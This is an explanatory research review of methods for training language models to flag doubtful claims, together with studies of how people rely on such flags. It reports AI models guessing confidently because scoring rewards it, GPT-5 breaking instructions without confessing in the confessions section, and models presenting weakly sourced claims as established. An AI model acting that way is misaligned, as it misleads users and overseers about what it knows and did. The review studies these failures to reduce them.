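Neither model had been told that some questions might be unanswerable. In earlier tests, such a warning raised the share of unanswerable questions on which GPT-4o chose "I don't know" from 3.7% to between 44.4% and 51.8%. A change of prompt was therefore enough to produce some of the missing flags. The warning may have made GPT-4o better at recognizing these questions, or just more likely to decline questions in general. To tell which, one would also need to know how often it declined questions it could have answered.

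## Training models to flag their likely errors

A warning in the prompt made GPT-4o decline more often, but a similar instruction can have no effect. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the researchers and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They blame developers for scoring models in a way that rewards a lucky guess but gives no credit for admitting ignorance. If they are right, the remedy is to change what training rewards, which several groups have tried.

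These groups trained models to state their confidence, to mark doubtful steps in their reasoning or to report that they had broken instructions. None of the groups trained a model to label claims as recalled or inferred.

### What accuracy scores reward

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If the test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess scores 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing is better whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. Developers who train models to do well on such tests are therefore training them to guess. The argument has since appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

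Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, a guess earns on average

$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$. For the model with a 30% chance:

| Threshold | Points off for a wrong answer | Average score for guessing | Better choice |
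|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.30 | Guess |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.07 | Guess |
| 50% | 1 | −0.40 | Decline |
| 75% | 3 | −1.80 | Decline |

(The paper gives a deduction of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

Accuracy can hide how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining, as two OpenAI models show. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate, but 76% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 54% for the newer one. Kalai and colleagues use the comparison to illustrate strategic guessing, but the two models differ in many other ways, so it doesn't measure the effect of scoring alone.

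The argument applies less directly to split prompts, which ask the model to answer and add a label. A model that writes "[Speculation] September 10" can still get the point if the date is correct. Accuracy scoring doesn't necessarily penalize the label, but it doesn't reward labeling the claims that need it. Wang and colleagues found that models stayed miscalibrated after training that rewarded only correct answers.

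### A reward for the honest number

To make a model's stated confidence informative, the reward has to depend on it. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, had a model answer a question and then state a confidence $p$ between 0 and 1. The reward was $2p-p^2$ if the answer was right and $-p^2$ if it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the average reward is

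$$q(2p-p^2)-(1-q)p^2=2qp-p^2=q^2-(p-q)^2$$

The model can't change $q^2$ by changing the number it writes. The other term, $-(p-q)^2$, is zero when $p=q$ and negative otherwise, so the model scores highest on average when it writes its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 30%, writing 30% scores 0.09 on average, while writing 90% scores −0.27.

This reward gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. Because of the point for correctness, an honest attempt with calibrated confidence $q$ earns $q^2$ on average, more than the zero earned by an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence.

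The derivation doesn't show how the model could estimate $q$. A model with no information about which of its answers were right would do best to write its average accuracy every time, which wouldn't help a reader find errors.

### What the trained numbers were worth

Guo and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with GRPO, a method that makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The improvement in calibration may be larger than these figures show, because calibration error as usually defined can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Before training, the model's average stated confidence was 86.9%, so that gap was 0.52, which is more than the reported error of 0.383.

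On questions where the untrained model stated a confidence of 70% or more, it was right in 24% of repeated attempts, compared with 78% after training. The share of wrong answers given with a confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%, though another 31% of wrong answers still had a confidence between 50% and 70%.

Across five collections of factual questions, the calibration error fell from 0.408 to 0.119. The next table shows what the trained model wrote for each collection. The last column is calculated from the other three.

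| Collection | Answers right | Average confidence when right | When wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 14% | 39% | 21% | 23% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28% | 70% | 34% | 44% |
| HotpotQA | 36% | 53% | 29% | 38% |
| Natural Questions | 48% | 58% | 43% | 50% |
| TriviaQA | 68% | 55% | 33% | 48% |

In every collection, the model was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so it had not just learned to report lower confidence on every answer. But it still showed the hard-easy effect after training. It was overconfident on 2WikiMultihopQA and underconfident on TriviaQA, which was much easier for it.

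Guo and colleagues also tested simpler methods on 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA. Asking the untrained model whether its answer was correct lowered the calibration error only from 0.357 to 0.340. Statistically correcting the model's confidence scores lowered the error to 0.166 at best, but more than half of the wrong answers still had a confidence above 50%. Training the model to imitate examples with better confidence scores removed most of these confident errors but lowered accuracy by two to three points. The GRPO model did best on calibration error, confident errors and accuracy. The size of its lead is uncertain, because the paper reports a calibration error of 0.036 for it in this comparison and 0.164 in the breakdown by collection.

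The trained Llama model used only seven different confidence values. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes this problem in other trained models, which give the same few confidence values to both right and wrong answers.

### A marker for doubtful steps

In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues trained the model to write a marker for uncertainty while it was still reasoning. This is closer to a split prompt, because the marker is a label and appears next to a particular step. They asked for it in the prompt and rewarded four outcomes:

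| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

They also deducted points for using the marker more than twice. The reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so it doesn't directly measure whether the marker is next to the faulty step.

These rewards imply a cutoff. Without a marker, the model earns $5q-2(1-q)=7q-2$ on average, and with one it earns $3.5q$. Writing the marker is better when $q$ is below 4/7, or about 57%. An earlier version of the reward used 5, 1, 0 and −1 for the same outcomes in the order right without a marker, right with one, wrong with one and wrong without. Its cutoff was 20%. Guo and colleagues tested both versions on 1,100 questions that they had kept out of training, and their figures are detailed enough to score the marker as a flag:

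| | Prompt only | Trained, 20% cutoff | Trained, 57% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers wrong | 70% | 51% | 53% |
| Answers flagged | 30% | 40% | 58% |
| Flag precision | 92% | 78% | 71% |
| Flag recall | 39% | 61% | 76% |
| Unflagged answers wrong | 61% | 33% | 30% |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

With the prompt alone, the model's flags were usually right, but it missed most of its errors. Training nearly doubled the flag recall, mostly by making the model flag more answers. The model got only slightly better at recognizing its errors, with AUROC rising from 0.66 to 0.70. The version with the lower cutoff separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better and flagged fewer answers. A developer can choose the cutoff through the reward.

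Unflagged errors also fell because the model's answers improved. Part of that improvement was in format, since the untrained model often ended its response without an answer. In a separate test on six collections, 59% of responses had a final answer line before training, and nearly all did afterwards.

Guo and colleagues report two figures for the share of errors covered after training, 88.2% and 58.7%. The first is the share of wrong answers that a complete system sent to a search tool, which rose from 128 of 848 (15.1%) before training to 576 of 653 after. That system used both the marker and a probe on the model's activations. The marker itself appeared on about 499 of the 653 wrong answers (76%), which is the relevant figure for someone who sees only the text.

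The second figure, 58.7%, comes from the six collections and has a different denominator. It is the share of *all* answers that were both wrong and marked, up from 38.0% before training. Since 71.5% of the trained model's answers were wrong, it marked 82% of its errors (58.7/71.5), compared with 46% before training.

In one of the odder false alarms, the model correctly answered that England last won the World Cup in 1966, then added the marker because it wasn't clear when they had "last" won. It also left some errors unmarked. When asked which sport has positions called driver, hole and point, it answered "golf" instead of water polo, in a single sentence with no reasoning in which a doubt could have appeared. Another unmarked answer, that the penalty for a refusal in show jumping is four faults, was counted as an error because the answer key lists three. Current international rules give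 four, so the model was right not to mark it.

A practical test of the flags is to use them to decide when to search for evidence. When the system searched only for answers to which the trained model assigned low confidence, it answered 41.6% of questions correctly and searched on 48.1% of them. Searching every time gave 28.4% accuracy, and using the untrained model's stated confidence to decide when to search gave 21.8%. The trained model may also have written better answers from the same evidence, so the flags may not account for all of the improvement.

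Training the model to write its confidence as a number left the structure of its activations almost unchanged at the position where it writes the number, while training it to write the marker changed the later layers considerably at the marker. Guo and colleagues conclude that number training mostly sharpened a signal the model already had. That fits the evidence that a model's activations can hold information about its accuracy that its stated confidence leaves out.

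### Training confidence in each claim

The reward is harder to design for long answers, because one response contains many claims, each with its own confidence number. CURE, the method in *Think Through Uncertainty*, has a model reason about a question and then list the claims it could make, each with a confidence from 0 to 1. The system drops claims below a confidence cutoff (0.8 in the main experiments) and writes the answer from the rest, with the numbers attached.

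The obvious approach is to reward the model for both correct claims and calibrated confidence. The researchers tried this with GRPO, adding a Brier term to the points for correct claims. After training, about 95% of the model's confidence numbers were above 0.9.

Reporting its true confidence is still the model's best choice under that reward, so the problem lies in how the model learns from it. GRPO compares whole answers that contain different claims, and most of the difference in their rewards comes from how many claims are right. If 84% of the claims are right, writing 95% beside every claim instead of 84% lowers the reward by only 0.012 points per claim. Replacing a wrong claim with a right one at 95% confidence raises it by about 1.9 points, and differences that large obscure the learning signal for confidence.

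CURE therefore trains the two separately. It trains confidence using DPO on pairs of responses that differ only in their confidence numbers and the reasoning about them. A later stage rewards correct claims and leaves out the parts of the response that express confidence. Each claim earns one point if right, minus a fixed penalty of 0.6 whether right or wrong, so making a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being right is above 60%.

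With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667 on FactBench, a set of questions that tend to produce hallucinations, and from 0.591 to 0.669 on LongFact. The "before" scores come from token probabilities, not from numbers the model stated. On biographies, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but the AUROC slipped from 0.691 to 0.676 and the calibration error grew from 0.124 to 0.189. The model wrote more accurate biographies, and its confidence was no better at picking out the remaining errors. (The paper's headline gain of 39.9% on biographies compares CURE's accuracy with the 47.1% of a rival training method.)

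LoVeC, which scores each sentence, produced useful confidence scores by training with GRPO on a reward that depended mainly on those scores. CURE's researchers also tried GRPO with a reward for confidence alone, but the AUROC stayed at about 0.60. The two results conflict, possibly because of differences in the data or in how the models wrote their answers.

### A training set without doubt

A small negative result shows another way training can lose the signal. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a preregistered attempt to train the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on its own track record. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. Cacioli converted the number of correct answers to each question into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten, and trained the model to write its most common answer with that confidence.

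Under the plan, training used only questions where the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. The AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 on new trivia questions, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. The target for the remaining questions was nearly always 95%, so the model learned to write a high number regardless of the question.

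Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model that trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence numbers scored 0.501, so the gain depended on matching the numbers to the questions. The trained model wrote almost nothing but 5% and 95%:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |
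| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |

These numbers are poor as probabilities but useful as flags. Half of all answers were wrong, and flagging the 5% answers gave a flag precision of 78% and a flag recall of 77%. But accuracy was still 7.5 points lower than before training, so a reader would get better flags but more wrong answers. The experiment used one small model and one training run, and Cacioli calls the rescue exploratory.

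The targets also reflect accuracy, because they are based on an answer key. A model that repeats the same myth ten times is consistent but gets a target of 5%. If such errors share recognizable features, training on them could teach the model to doubt some errors that comparing its repeated answers would never expose.

### Training faithfulness instead

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) mainly trained models to report their own consistency. A model states its confidence in each sentence, and the researchers compare that confidence with how consistently the model makes the same claim in other attempts. The reward depends mainly on how closely the two match, and less on correct answers, calibration and format.

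They also ask the model to predict what share of its confidence numbers will agree with its consistency. If it predicts $F_{\text{pred}}$ and the true share is $F_{\text{gold}}$, its self-assessment score is

$$Z=1-(F_{\text{pred}}-F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

When a response is more faithful than average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its learning signal by $1+Z$. Among these responses, the model therefore learns most from those whose faithfulness it predicted well.

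The researchers trained on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on ten collections, including mathematics and science. The table gives a faithfulness score, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With metacognitive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were given a special prompt but no training, scored 0.61 and 0.70. These scores use a refined version of the metric on which a model could get up to 0.75 by hedging every claim equally. If the refined version has a similar ceiling for uniform hedging, only the trained models have scored above it.

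A second model can turn the numbers into hedging words with almost no loss of faithfulness. Human judges preferred the resulting wording to that of an earlier training method at least 95% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit to the context.

This training can teach a model to flag claims on which its answers vary, but it does little to make the model flag an error it makes every time, such as the Einstein myth.

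### Confessions

OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed and states whether it did. The confession is rewarded only for honesty, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a violation. In one example, the model had to write sentences of 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" after a sentence of a different length, then admitted that it had not followed the instruction. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) reports that, in tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke instructions without confessing only 4.4% of the time. That figure appears to be a share of all responses, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), explains that honest confessions fail more often when the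 model was confused than when it misbehaved on purpose. A deliberate shortcut is easy to report because the model can point to what it did. A false date usually comes from confusion, so confessions are likely to work worst on the mistakes that users want to find when they ask a model to separate recalled claims from inferred ones.

### New subjects and larger models

Users ask about subjects that the training did not cover, so trained flags have to work on those too. Calibration often improves on new subjects while discrimination does not. Wang and colleagues trained models on examples with better confidence numbers, and the calibration error on new kinds of task fell from 0.469 to 0.255. The AUROC on those tasks also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612, so the confidence numbers became more realistic but less useful for choosing what to check. Adding reinforcement learning that takes confidence into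 account gave the best overall results. Cacioli's model also discriminated less well outside its training subject, with an AUROC of 0.774 on trivia but 0.616 on a multiple-choice exam that the training had not covered.

Some methods carry over better to new subjects. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that training on mathematics improved calibration on science and trivia questions, although some miscalibration remained. The faithfulness training of Liu and colleagues worked almost as well when the training questions were mathematical word problems, averaging 0.80 across the ten collections instead of 0.81. For a model, matching its own consistency may vary less between subjects than predicting its accuracy, since the same level of consistency can mean 90% accuracy on one subject and 50% on another.

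*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the most worrying result for answers that mix recalled and inferred claims. Its probes on activations transferred between similar collections but not reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics. If the confidence a model writes depends on similar information, 80% beside a recalled date may not mean the same as 80% beside a calculated sum. A separate estimator might help. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a companion that learned confidence on mathematics reached an AUROC of 0.726 on factual questions, compared with 0.624 to 0.667 for three other methods. However, the estimate comes from the companion and is not a flag that the model itself writes.

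Later training can also undo the gains. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), a model trained first on tool use and then on chemistry kept its abilities, but its calibration error on chemistry was 0.513. Developers update chatbots often and would have to retest the flags each time.

There is little evidence on the largest models. Guo and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Cacioli and the CURE researchers all trained models with at most 8 billion parameters. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports consistent gains in models with up to 14 billion, and the larger model in *CALIBER* has 30 billion. OpenAI's confession experiment trained a leading model, but only a little. Current leading models differ greatly in how often they decline questions they can't answer, so size alone doesn't make a model do this reliably.

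Larger models might be harder to train this way. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model with no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model with some Māori has to assess whether that is enough to answer. Stronger models also make fewer mistakes on ordinary training questions, which leaves fewer examples of when to express doubt. The Gemma model failed when a filter removed such examples, and CURE's joint training drifted toward high confidence as correct claims became more common. Giving the rarer wrong claims more weight raised CURE's AUROC only from 0.620 to 0.621. Developers of stronger models would probably need to look for questions those models still get wrong.

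## What a reader gains and loses by relying on the flags

Flags that pick out errors better than chance still help only if the reader uses them well. They can help the reader choose which claims to check, yet make the reader worse at judging how far to believe the rest.

### Ten checks for fifty claims

Suppose an answer has 50 claims, five of them wrong, and the reader has time to check ten. Checking ten at random finds one error on average. If the model flags ten claims with a flag recall of 60%, checking those ten finds three errors and leaves two among the 40 unchecked claims.

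A model that labels everything it can't verify, as the Reality Filter requires, might flag 34 claims. Even if those include all five errors, a reader who can check only ten of them will find about 1.5 errors on average.

| Ten claims to check | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 1 | 4 |
| All ten flagged claims | 3 | 2 |
| Ten of 34 flagged claims | 1.5 | 3.5 |

If a reader has time to check only some or all of the flagged claims, the expected number of errors found is the number of checks multiplied by the flag precision. That precision is 30% with ten flags and about 15% with 34, so the second model's better recall doesn't help a reader who runs out of time. Confidence numbers are more useful here than unranked labels such as [Inference], because the reader can start with the lowest of the 34.

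The reader also has to decide what to do with the 24 flagged claims left unchecked. About 3.5 are wrong and 20.5 are right, so deleting them all would remove nearly six correct claims for every error.

### Trust in the claims without a flag

Before the reader sees any flags, each claim has a 10% chance of being wrong. With ten flags and 60% recall, two of the 40 unflagged claims are wrong, so each unflagged claim has a 5% chance of being wrong and the reader can reasonably trust it a little more.

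Readers may go further and stop doubting the unflagged claims altogether. A skeptical reader who checks ten claims at random might find one of five errors and believe only 40% of the other four, because the rest sound odd. This leaves the reader believing 1.6 false claims on average. With the flags, the same reader finds three errors but believes the remaining two, which is slightly worse.

More generally, let $r$ be the recall of the ten flags, and let $b_0$ and $b_1$ be the shares of unchecked errors that the reader believes without flags and with them. The flags do more harm than good when

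$$5(1-r)\,b_1 > 4\,b_0$$

The worst case is a reader who believes every unflagged claim ($b_1=1$). The table shows how good the flags must be to make up for that.

| Unchecked errors the reader would have believed without flags | Flag recall needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 90% | 28% |
| 70% | 44% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 30% | 76% |

Flags are therefore safest for people who would have believed nearly everything anyway, and riskiest for careful readers.

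Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found this kind of added trust with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. They attached fact-checkers' warnings to some false headlines. The warnings modestly lowered belief in those headlines, but participants who saw them rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. Even careful readers can make this mistake, because if they assume that someone has checked all the headlines, they have good reason to trust the ones without a warning more.

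Labels on AI-generated images had a similar effect in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025). When the labels were in use, participants were more likely to believe misleading claims illustrated with unlabeled, human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labeled, AI-generated images. The labels described where the images came from, but participants apparently took them as a judgment of the claims, much as a user might read [Inference] as "probably wrong".

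### How people read a model's uncertainty

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested how people react to hedging words used by 2023 chatbots. They showed 25 participants questions about little-known capital cities, along with only the opening of each answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's". Participants decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers, but relied on both the confident ones and those with plain openings, such as "The answer is", nearly 90% of the time.

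If readers believe 90% of the errors in an answer without flags, a flag recall of 28% is enough to break even in the 50-claim example. But the 90% comes from plain openings that appeared among hedged ones in this test, and the contrast may have already raised readers' trust in them. The participants also knew little about the subject, and someone reading about a familiar one would probably start with more doubt.

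In a second experiment, participants answered 50 questions and learned after each one whether they had been right to rely on the model, which was wrong half the time. When its hedges appeared only on wrong answers, people made the right decision 97% of the time. Zhou and colleagues then introduced two kinds of fault into the first 20 questions, with 25 new participants for each. The figures show how often people decided correctly:

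| Fault in the first 20 questions | While the fault lasted | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers worded confidently | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers worded with a hedge | 66% | 98% |

People recovered from false alarms, but five missed errors still affected their decisions after the wording had become reliable again. They had also begun to trust hedged answers somewhat more often. This is a reason to value flag recall for more than the errors that flags catch directly. Most users also never learn which unflagged claims were wrong, so they have less chance to adjust their trust than these participants did.

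Without flags, people are poor judges of whether a model's answers are correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared a model's confidence in its answers with the confidence of people who had read its explanations. The people's confidence had a much higher calibration error, mainly because they overestimated the answers' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The models' confidence contained useful information about their likely errors that their ordinary explanations did not convey.

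Showing readers factuality scores can raise their trust in a model as well as lower it. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), participants rated a model as more trustworthy when they saw factuality scores, in any of six display formats, than when they saw none. People who had first thought the response inaccurate came to trust the model more, while those who had thought it accurate came to trust it less. Some of this change would happen without the scores, because extreme first ratings tend to move toward the average when people rate again.

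General disclaimers can also increase trust. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that some people took a warning that AI content might be inaccurate as a sign of honesty. One participant trusted the information more because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. An answer full of [Inference] and [Speculation] labels might make the same impression, even if the labels are in the wrong places.

### Trials with and without flags

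The most direct evidence comes from experiments that compare people's accuracy with and without flags. Two from 2026 reached different results, and neither used "recalled" and "inferred" labels.

Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, had GPT-5 write documents about invented companies, along with answers based on them. They planted contradictions and unsupported statements in many of the answers. Twelve participants answered three multiple-choice questions about each answer within five minutes, and could open the documents to check. Each participant worked through 20 answers with each of four displays:

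| Display | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78.1% |
| Doubtful sentences in one color | 84.4% |
| Separate colors for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colors and a short explanation | 86.9% |

The highlighting reduced wrong answers by 29 to 43%, but its flags were far better than any a model has been shown to write about its own claims. They came from a separate run of GPT-5 that compared each sentence with the documents. It caught all 104 bad sentences and wrongly marked 19 good ones, which gives a flag recall of 100% and a flag precision of 85%. Even in the best case, people using these flags still answered about one question in eight wrong.

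Participants ranked the display with explanations as the most useful, although it was not measurably better than the colors alone. With the explanations, they opened the documents about 9 times per 20 answers instead of 12. That difference is uncertain, but several participants said the explanations saved them effort.

Kamei and colleagues also tested faulty flags, reversing the labels on 10 of the 20 answers in a fifth set. Participants got 78.6% of the questions right where the labels were reversed and 90.0% where they were not. The first figure is close to the result with no highlighting, so the reversed labels may have removed the benefit of highlighting without doing much further harm. The two halves contained different questions, though, and this test always came last.

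Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found no benefit from flags. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, along with answers from GPT-4o mini that were right half the time. People could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no flags. A second saw the model's stated confidence in the whole answer, and a third saw its stated confidence in each supporting argument. The fourth saw words shaded according to their token probabilities.

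| Flags | Final answers correct | Agreed with the model | Searched the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 67.4% | 34.2% |
| Whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% | no clear change |
| Each argument | 64.6% | 66.9% | 24.7% |
| Each word | 64.8% | 73.0% | no clear change |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Shading the words made people agree with the model more but had no clear effect on how well they told its right answers from its wrong ones. People who saw a number beside each argument clicked fewer links and searched less, and most of the drop in searches came on questions the model had answered correctly. They searched 15.7% of the time when the model was right and 33.9% of the time when it was wrong. Flags are meant to spare readers from checking correct answers, but here doing so didn't lead to better decisions.

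The quality of the flags may explain why the trials disagree. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used a model's ordinary confidence estimates, which are often too high on wrong answers. They also balanced the questions by whether the model's answer was correct and how much uncertainty was shown. If high uncertainty was as common on right answers as on wrong ones, no reader could have used the flags to do better. The medical questions were also harder to check than facts in a document that readers could open with one click.

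How a flag directs attention matters too. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that marks doubtful phrases in a long answer, ranks them and explains what might be wrong with each. The program estimates doubt from signals recorded while the model writes, not from the model's stated confidence. Eighteen people reviewed one answer with this program and another with a plain label of low, medium or high support on every sentence. They could make only five checks per answer, a limit much like that of the reader with 50 claims.

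With the plain labels, people used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on claims that were right. With U-Lens they used 0.13, and they finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. Their judgments of the checked claims were correct 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the plain labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody worked without flags, so the study can't show how much either version helped.

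Participants also described the loss. One said that if U-Lens had not marked an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another reported reading the unmarked text less carefully, while a third spent extra time looking for problems in the parts that U-Lens had not marked. But some said that U-Lens had made them check details they would otherwise have taken for granted, such as a birthplace.

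### Summaries and handoffs

The person who relies on a claim may never see the original answer, because people ask chatbots to shorten reports and AI agents pass notes to one another. A flag is useful to the final reader only if it is still attached to the claim after these steps.

Models often change how certain a text sounds when they rewrite it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. In one case, a report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for what an X-ray showed, and Qwen3's paraphrase gave it as the explanation. Even when the models only had to paraphrase a scientific finding, 37.5 to 64% of their paraphrases differed from the original in certainty. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

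Repeated rewriting can make this worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round of paraphrasing and 40% after five. Telling the models to preserve meaning and certainty and to add nothing unsupported lowered the share of altered scientific paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%. It also made increases in certainty about as common as decreases. GPT-5.4 mini rated the changes, and its ratings were closer to the human consensus than a typical single rater's. The hedges in this study came from human authors, but paraphrasing can drop a model's own hedges just as easily.

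The form of a flag affects whether it survives compression. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) studied the notes that AI agents store as memory, writing 60 claims in two ways: with the source and the doubt in parentheses after the claim, or with them on separate lines headed SOURCE and CERTAINTY. A model then compressed each note, together with seven others, into 25 or 12 words. Another model read the result and reported whether the claim still appeared as doubtful.

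| Compressing model | Doubt survived in parentheses | Doubt survived as a labeled field |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.8% | 56.1% |

A preregistered repeat with 60 new claims gave almost the same difference for Haiku. Making the parenthetical version longer did not improve it, so length does not explain the labeled fields' advantage. The labeled fields did worst where two sources disagreed, because a single SOURCE field had to hold both.

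The low percentages make the loss look worse than it is because they count claims that the model dropped entirely, which mislead nobody. With the 25-word limit, Haiku stored 28% of the claims as plain facts when the flags were in parentheses, but only 11% when they were in labeled fields. A reader who wants a summary to keep the flags might therefore ask for a separate line or table column for each label. The Reality Filter's bracketed tag at the start of a sentence falls between Kwon's two forms, and nobody has tested how well summaries preserve it.

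A claim's apparent origin can also change when one model passes it to another. Suppose one model infers a date and writes it in a report, and a second model reads the report. If asked where the date came from, the second model can truthfully say it came from a document, even though the first model inferred it and no one checked it.

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested a closely related failure, in which a model presents a weakly sourced claim as established. In each of 100 scenarios, the model read five web pages that repeated an invented claim, such as the founding date of a town, and all five depended on a single weak source, such as an anonymous forum post. Seven of the 12 models presented the claim as established in 29 to 96% of the scenarios. The other five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in at most 5%, and still accepted most claims that had independent support.

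In a separate task, models had to state how each person in a chain of reports had learned a fact. Someone who hears it from the witness has first-hand testimony, and everyone further along has hearsay. Several models labeled hearsay as first-hand testimony. GPT-4o mini did this with 41 of 60 relayed reports, even when a list stated who had told whom. Four models made no mistakes.

Recognizing a weak source was not enough to get the warning to the next reader. Jiao and colleagues had four models label the source of each claim and also write a briefing. The same model then answered from the briefing alone, without seeing the pages again. The table gives the results for the 100 claims with weak sources:

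| Model | Weak sources it labeled correctly | Called established, from the briefing | With its own label attached | With Claude Opus's label attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o identified nearly all the weak sources but usually left the warning out of its prose. Attaching the label fixed this almost completely, and a label written as a fixed English sentence worked as well as a data field. The models in the table are old, and each briefing covered a single claim, so warnings might be lost more often in a report with 50 labeled claims.

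The models followed wrong labels as consistently as correct ones. When a weaker model had mislabeled 41 of the weak sources as independent, the four models called the claim established in 159 of 164 cases. Agents in a chain could pass along a "recalled" label on a fabricated detail in the same way, and the later ones would have less opportunity than the first to notice the mistake.

### Deciding what to check and what to trust

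Flags work well for deciding which claims to check first. They only need to beat chance for this, and a wrong flag wastes one check. The order should also depend on how much harm an error would do. In the 50-claim example, a flagged claim has a 30% chance of being wrong and an unflagged one has a 5% chance. If an error in an unflagged claim would do more than six times as much harm, it makes sense to check that claim first. For example, an unflagged drug dose may deserve checking before a flagged date of birth.

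Flags must catch far more of the errors if a reader is going to trust every unflagged claim. If each of the five errors independently has a 60% chance of being flagged, the model flags all five in 8% of answers ($0.6^5\approx0.08$). For the unflagged part to be free of errors 95% of the time, each error would need about a 99% chance of being flagged. Rewording the question can also move a claim across the cutoff. So a missing flag is a poor reason to publish a claim unchecked or to let an agent act on it.

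Imperfect flags from a split prompt are still better than none for a reader who will make ten checks either way, if the flags pick out errors better than chance and the reader stays about as skeptical of everything else. With the same ten checks, the reader might then find three errors instead of one. The trial by Kamei and colleagues shows that good flags can help people.

A reader who checks the ten flagged claims finds three errors. Finding that many by checking claims at random would take 30 checks on average, so the flags save 20 checks. But an editor who uses the flags to replace more thorough checking can miss errors. If the editor would have checked all 50 claims and now checks only the flagged ones, two errors remain.

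Readers can guard against this by also checking some unflagged claims. If the reader in the example checks eight flagged claims and two unflagged ones, they find 2.5 errors on average instead of three. After 20 such answers, the reader has checked 40 unflagged claims and should have found about two errors in them. Finding eight would be a clear sign that the flags miss far more errors than the reader had assumed.
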